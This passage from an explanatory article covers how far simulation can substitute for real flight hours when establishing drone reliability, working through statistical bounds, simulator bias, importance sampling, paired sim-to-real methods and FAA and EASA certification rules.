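MK30s have since hit thinner obstacles. On November 18, 2025, one clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas, and made an emergency landing. *Amazon Drone Damages Michigan Resident's Garage* (Daleo, 2026) reports that a year later, another struck a power line in Michigan after a delivery and crashed into a garage. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* states that the FAA and NTSB are investigating. Neither case has a published technical cause. If detection was the problem, simulated scenes need realistic wires as well as cranes and trees. At 10 metres, a 1 cm cable covers less than half a pixel in the same 640-pixel camera, so the test result would depend heavily on how the simulator draws it.

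## What passed tests allow one to claim about reliability

A clean test record does not prove that a drone never fails, but it limits how often the drone can fail. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of flying *T* hours without a failure is then *e^(−λT)*. To find the limit at 95% confidence, a tester calculates the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

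- *e^(−λT) = 0.05*
- *λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. This means that if the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty test campaigns of that length would finish without a failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. Similarly, after 300 flights without a failure, one can claim with the same confidence that the probability of failure per flight is below about 1%.

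The upper limit on the failure rate can be weak even after thousands of test flights, as with the 6,300 Amazon made with the MK30. Even if none had failed, the limit would be 3/6,300, or one failure in 2,100 flights. Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to FLYING Magazine. At one flight per delivery, that limit would allow about 240,000 failures a year.

To show a rate below one failure per million hours, a team needs 3 million test hours without a failure. A single drone would have to fly nonstop for 342 years. A hundred simulators running at ten times real time produce 1,000 simulated hours every hour, so they would need 125 days. If one failure occurs during the test, the upper limit on the failure rate after *T* hours rises from 3.0/*T* to 4.7/*T*, and the same claim requires 4.7 million hours.

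### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats the runs as independent. In a deterministic simulator such as SIH, flying one mission a million times with the same seed provides no more evidence than flying it once. Different seeds help, but flights over the same simulated town still share its buildings and weather model.

The test must also contain the same mix of conditions as real operation. Suppose strong gusts cause one failure per 1,000 hours of gusty flight, and nothing else causes any. If gusts are present 10% of the time in reality, the drone fails once in 10,000 hours. If they are present in only 1% of the simulated hours, the simulated drone fails once in 100,000 hours. Flight lengths must match too. A timer that overflows after 71.6 minutes will never overflow in ten-minute test flights, even if they add up to 3 million hours.

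Finally, the software must stay the same. After a change, the hours already tested count only if the team can argue that the change does not affect the behaviour they tested. For many teams, a 125-day test would last longer than the time between two releases.

### More simulation does not remove simulator error

The bound from simulated flights applies to the simulated drone. To apply it to the real one, a team has to add the largest plausible difference between the two. Suppose that comparisons with real flights have shown that the real and simulated failure probabilities differ by at most 0.01 per flight:

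| Clean simulated flights | Limit for the simulated drone | Limit for the real drone |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.010001 |

No number of simulated flights brings the last column below 0.01. About 300 clean real flights would show the same thing without a simulator.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between an estimate from simulation and one from real-world tests into three parts: chance variation in the simulated sample, chance variation in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More data reduces the chance variation, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on self-driving cars, reaches the same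 conclusion.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for a self-driving car. In 500 real scenarios, the car has 17 near misses (3.4%), and in 2,000 simulated ones it has 45 (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, meets the 95% requirement.

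The second step makes extra simulation look more useful than it is, because the share of near misses also happens to rise from 2.25% to 2.55% in the doubled sample. If it had stayed at 2.25%, the confidence would have reached only about 84%, since most of the chance variation comes from the 500 real scenarios. After the simulator passes, 50,000 further runs put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, but with a tolerance of 2 points on either side, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%.

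The difference between simulated and real results measured with one version of the software may not hold for the next. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) compares two controllers that learned to steer a quadrotor around obstacles by imitating an expert. The simpler one avoided a collision in 41% of simulated flights but only 25% of real ones. The other, trained with deliberate disturbances, reached 73% in simulation and did about as well in real flights. A team that had measured the simulator's error with the second controller would have expected almost no error with the first. When the researchers restarted the simulation from the moment just before one of the real collisions, the simpler controller avoided the obstacle, so repeating that simulated test would have produced more false passes.

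### Importance sampling

If failures are rare, random simulation wastes most runs on flights in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur. It compensates by weighting each result by the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose strong gusts occur in 1% of flights and make the drone crash in 10% of those, while it never crashes in calm air. The true crash probability is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. A team can run 1,000 simulations in two ways:

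- With the real mix of weather, about 10 flights have strong gusts, and the team expects one crash. It could easily see none, or three.
- With gusts in half the flights, the team expects 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001.

Both methods give the right answer on average, but the first has a standard error of 100% of the true value, compared with 14% for the second. The first method would need about 53,000 flights to match the second's accuracy. Adaptive stress testing also looks for dangerous conditions, but on its own it only finds failures and doesn't estimate their probability, which requires the weights.

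The method can go badly wrong if the tester misjudges where the danger lies. If the team simulated only gusty flights, it would never discover a bug that crashes the drone in calm air. If it simulated very few calm flights, a single crash among them would have so much weight that it dominated the estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* by always drawing part of the sample from normal conditions. If a share *α* of the runs comes from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the normal mix, no weight can exceed *1/(1 − α)*. In their drone example, *α* = 0.15, so the largest possible weight is 1.18.

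The simulated quadrotor had to stay above 0.92 metres after the first second and below 1.5 metres for five seconds, starting from slightly different positions, speeds and angles. With a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 0.0138 for the probability of breaking this rule, and ordinary sampling gave 0.0143. The best estimate of the true probability, from 100 million runs, was 0.0137. The gain from importance sampling is small in absolute terms, partly because a violation in 1.4% of runs is not very rare and partly because the predicted danger zone missed some of the failures. All three figures describe the simulated drone and don't account for simulator error.

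### Why the share of survived faults is not a reliability figure

Khan and colleagues' simulated drone completed about 120 of 840 missions with injected IMU faults, or 14%. Most real flights have no such fault, so this figure doesn't predict how many missions a real drone would complete. Even surviving 99% of injected faults wouldn't make a drone reliable, because fault-injection campaigns usually test each type of fault equally often, while real faults have very different frequencies.

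Zhao and colleagues give the general formula. If *p(i)* is the probability of failure under condition *i*, and *q(i)* is how often that condition occurs, the overall failure probability is:

*P = Σ p(i) · q(i)*

Here is an example with two invented faults, each injected the same number of times:

| Fault | Flights survived | How often it occurs | Contribution to *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gyroscopes freeze | 0% | Once in 100,000 flights | 0.00001 |
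| Short loss of satellite signal | 99% | Once in 50 flights | 0.00020 |

The drone survives 49.5% of the injected faults, and gyroscope faults and signal loss together cause a failure in about one flight in 4,800. If the developers made the drone survive every gyroscope fault, it would survive 99.5% of the injected faults, but the probability of failure per flight would fall by only 5%. Halving the failures after signal loss would reduce that probability by almost half, even though the share of faults survived would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point.

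The fault frequencies have to come from maintenance records, flight logs or component data, and they depend on the route. If the drone often flies under bridges and loses the signal in one flight out of ten, the failure probability rises to about one in 1,000. The injected faults also need realistic sizes and durations, since a drone may survive a two-second signal loss but crash after a thirty-second one.

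Counting bugs has a similar weakness. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds a hundred such bugs improves the software less than an ordinary test flight that finds one bug that would cause a failure every five years.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real flights

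To correct for simulator error without flying thousands of missions, a team can fly a few missions both in reality and in simulation. The average difference between the paired results then corrects a larger set of simulated ones:

*estimate = average of (real − simulated) in the pairs + average of the extra simulated runs*

Suppose the real drone succeeds in 54 of 60 missions (90%) and the simulated drone succeeds in 57 of the same 60 (95%). The simulated drone then flies 2,000 more missions and succeeds in 94% of them. Subtracting the 5-point gap between the simulated and real success rates gives a corrected estimate of 89%. This correction applies only if the extra missions come from the same mix as the paired ones.

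How much this helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between paired results, which measures whether the missions that go badly in simulation also go badly in reality. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a version that gives the simulated results the best possible weight. For *n* pairs and *k* extra simulations, they derive:

*variance of the estimate = (variance of one real result / n) × (1 − ρ² · k / (k + n))*

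As *k* grows, the last factor approaches *1 − ρ²* and never falls below it. The table shows what 100 paired flights are worth with unlimited simulation.

| Correlation | Remaining variance | Equivalent number of real flights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |
| 0.99 | 2% | about 5,000 |

Luo and colleagues estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections, using a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 real drives with 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and adding simulations brought a negligible gain.

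The researchers then trained a small model to predict the robot's real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper states that matching the new accuracy would otherwise have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems to exclude the tests used to train the model. Over all 200 real tests, the variance fell by only about 6%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 paired trials and correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, their method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25% and 20%, respectively. In a third experiment, the correlation was close to zero and simulation did not reduce the number. Their confidence intervals are valid even for small samples. They warn that intervals from the method with weighted simulations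 can be too narrow with few pairs, because the team must estimate the variance from those same pairs.

Two 2026 papers propose using simulators to place bets on real results. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026) uses the bets to weight the real trials, which can make the average more accurate. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends the idea to confidence intervals. For every possible success rate, the tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can therefore rule out any rate for which the money reaches 20 units.

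For example, to test a success rate of 80%, the tester might multiply the money by 1.2 after each success and by 0.2 after each failure. If the rate is 80%, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. After 17 successes in a row, the money reaches 1.2¹⁷ ≈ 22 units, which is enough to rule out 80%. The simulators only determine how much to bet and in which direction. With a good simulator, the tester can rule out wrong rates sooner. A poor one widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The tester can also stop after any flight, which most traditional methods don't allow. The proof requires that flights be independent and conditions stay the same. The new method's examples use synthetic data.

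These results come from cars, a walking robot and robot arms, so drone teams would have to measure the correlation themselves. The methods estimate averages, such as the mean landing error or the success rate, and are much less useful for rare crashes. If none of 60 paired flights crashes in reality, the pairs contain almost no information about whether the simulator predicts crashes.

### Butler and Finelli's argument and the replies

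In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that no practical amount of testing can establish the reliability required of software on which lives depend. They consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

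They also reject three ways around the problem:

- Faster testing. A flight control program handles at least ten inputs a second, and the tester cannot reduce that number. In 1993, Butler and Finelli expected tests to run no faster than real time. A hundred modern simulators at ten times real time would still need over 1,100 years for 10 billion hours.
- Extrapolating from past improvement. In one experiment, removing bugs from a program reduced its failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.
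- Running several versions of the program and taking a majority vote. The calculation works only if the versions fail independently. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

A year of testing may not reveal a weakness shared by a drone's redundant flight computers. Suppose each of three software versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If a shared weakness makes two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of continuous testing still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. A team that assumed independence would then underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of more than 300.

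Much of the later discussion accepts the arithmetic but disputes how widely the conclusion applies. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns failure rates below one in 10 million hours. They call anything between that and one in 1,000 hours moderate reliability, which includes a drone with a target of one failure per million hours. Testing for three million hours is feasible in simulation, and also in real flight for a large fleet. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore worries that standards will therefore omit quantification, and that teams which only follow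 the standards will miss chances to reduce risk.

Another reply is to add evidence from outside the tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited statement of prior confidence and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose reviews and proofs have made engineers 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10 million hours. In the worst case, that 90% sits exactly at this rate, and the other 10% sits just above the target of one in a million hours. After *T* clean hours, the confidence that the drone meets the target is:

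*0.9 · e^(−T/10,000,000) / (0.9 · e^(−T/10,000,000) + 0.1 · e^(−T/1,000,000))*

With a prior confidence of 90%, this approach reaches 95% confidence after about 830,000 hours, compared with 3 million for the classical method. If the prior confidence is only 50%, it takes 3.3 million hours. The reduction therefore depends on how well the team can justify the 90% prior, which is much harder to check than a count of flight hours.

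Even with prior knowledge, the amount of testing required may be impractical. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) examines the claim that a self-driving car causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The research organisation RAND calculated, using classical statistics, that supporting this claim would take about 5 billion miles of driving, and the paper finds that the Bayesian methods also require a prohibitive number. Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore still holds for the most demanding targets, but it is not a reason to avoid measuring the reliability of a small drone.

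### What regulators accept at the end of 2026

The FAA developed durability and reliability testing to certify small drones. Matternet's M2 delivery drone was one of the first to pass, and received its type certificate in 2022. The manufacturer must fly the drone across the full range of permitted weights, temperatures, winds and other conditions. None of these flights may end in a crash, a loss of control or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. The manufacturer must report every flight an aircraft makes after it starts the tests, so that bad flights can't be left out. It must also show by test that the drone can handle probable failures, such as the loss of GPS or the radio link.

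This resembles the failure-free bound but uses real flights instead of simulated ones. The criteria require flight tests, so simulated hours do not count. Simulation can still help the manufacturer find problems before the official flights begin.

Part 108, a rule the FAA proposed in August 2025, would change how the agency approves drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that existing rules require a drone to stay visible to people on the ground, with limited exceptions. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), manufacturers would declare that their drones comply with industry standards for design, production and testing, instead of obtaining a type certificate. The FAA would first have to accept those standards, which would then largely determine how much simulation counts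 toward approval.

Part 108 was not yet in force in early December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under White House review since July 10 and was legally due by December 7. The FAA had missed its deadline for the proposal by almost a year.

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, uses a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) for flights of medium risk. SORA combines the danger to people on the ground with the danger of hitting other aircraft, and assigns the operation to one of six levels. Higher levels require stronger evidence from the operator. At the lowest of three levels of assurance, a declaration is enough. At the middle level, the operator needs supporting evidence, which can come from tests, analysis, simulation or operational experience. At the highest, a competent third party checks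 the evidence.

SORA thus gives simulation a formal role that the FAA's flight-test criteria do not, but operators who use it must show that the simulated environment is valid for their planned operation. At level four, the operator may lose control of the operation at most once in 10,000 flight hours. By the failure-free bound, demonstrating this requires 30,000 hours without a loss of control. A hundred simulators running at ten times real time could produce those hours in 30 hours, but the result would be weak evidence of reliability unless the simulated failures were shown to match real ones. For level four, EASA verifies the drone's design, and for levels five and six it requires a type certificate.

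NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, offers a way to judge evidence from simulated tests, though it is not a rule for drone operators. It rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on several factors, including verification (whether the program solves its equations correctly), validation (whether the results match reality), the quality of the input data and the treatment of uncertainty. The highest rating for validation requires agreement with measurements from the real system. The standard does not set a minimum score for every use, so the people who rely on the simulation have to decide what scores they need. A quadrotor model might deserve a high rating for hovering in calm air and a low one for flying in gusts, even though it uses the same code for both.

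### Where simulation can replace flight hours

How far simulation can replace test flights depends on the reliability claim being made. The table is a judgement based on the methods and experiments above, not a regulator's rule.

| Claim | Role of simulated tests | Real evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failsafe responds correctly to a detected fault | Can replace most flights | A few checks that the real sensor and driver report the fault in the same way |
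| A software change has not broken earlier missions | Can replace most repeat flights | A short flight, plus bench tests if drivers or timing changed |
| The drone lands within 20 cm of the target on average | Can reduce the number of flights if the correlation is high | Paired flights |
| The drone copes with a fault that is too dangerous to fly | Often the main evidence | Milder versions of the fault, flown over a net or an empty field |
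| The drone crashes less than once in a million hours | Supports the claim | Flight hours in normal operation, and an estimate of simulator error |
| A sensor fails less than once in 10,000 hours | None | Component tests and maintenance records |

Tests with real aircraft can still require care. According to FLYING Magazine, two of Amazon's drones collided in September 2024 during tests of how they fly with a failed engine. Simulating such a test first costs little and may reveal a conflict between the drones' flight paths.

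Most of the evidence for the crash rate has to come from drones already in service. A fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly two hours a day needs about four years to collect 3 million hours, and few operators leave their software unchanged for that long. Operators can start with flights over empty land, where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone, and move to busier areas as their flight record grows.
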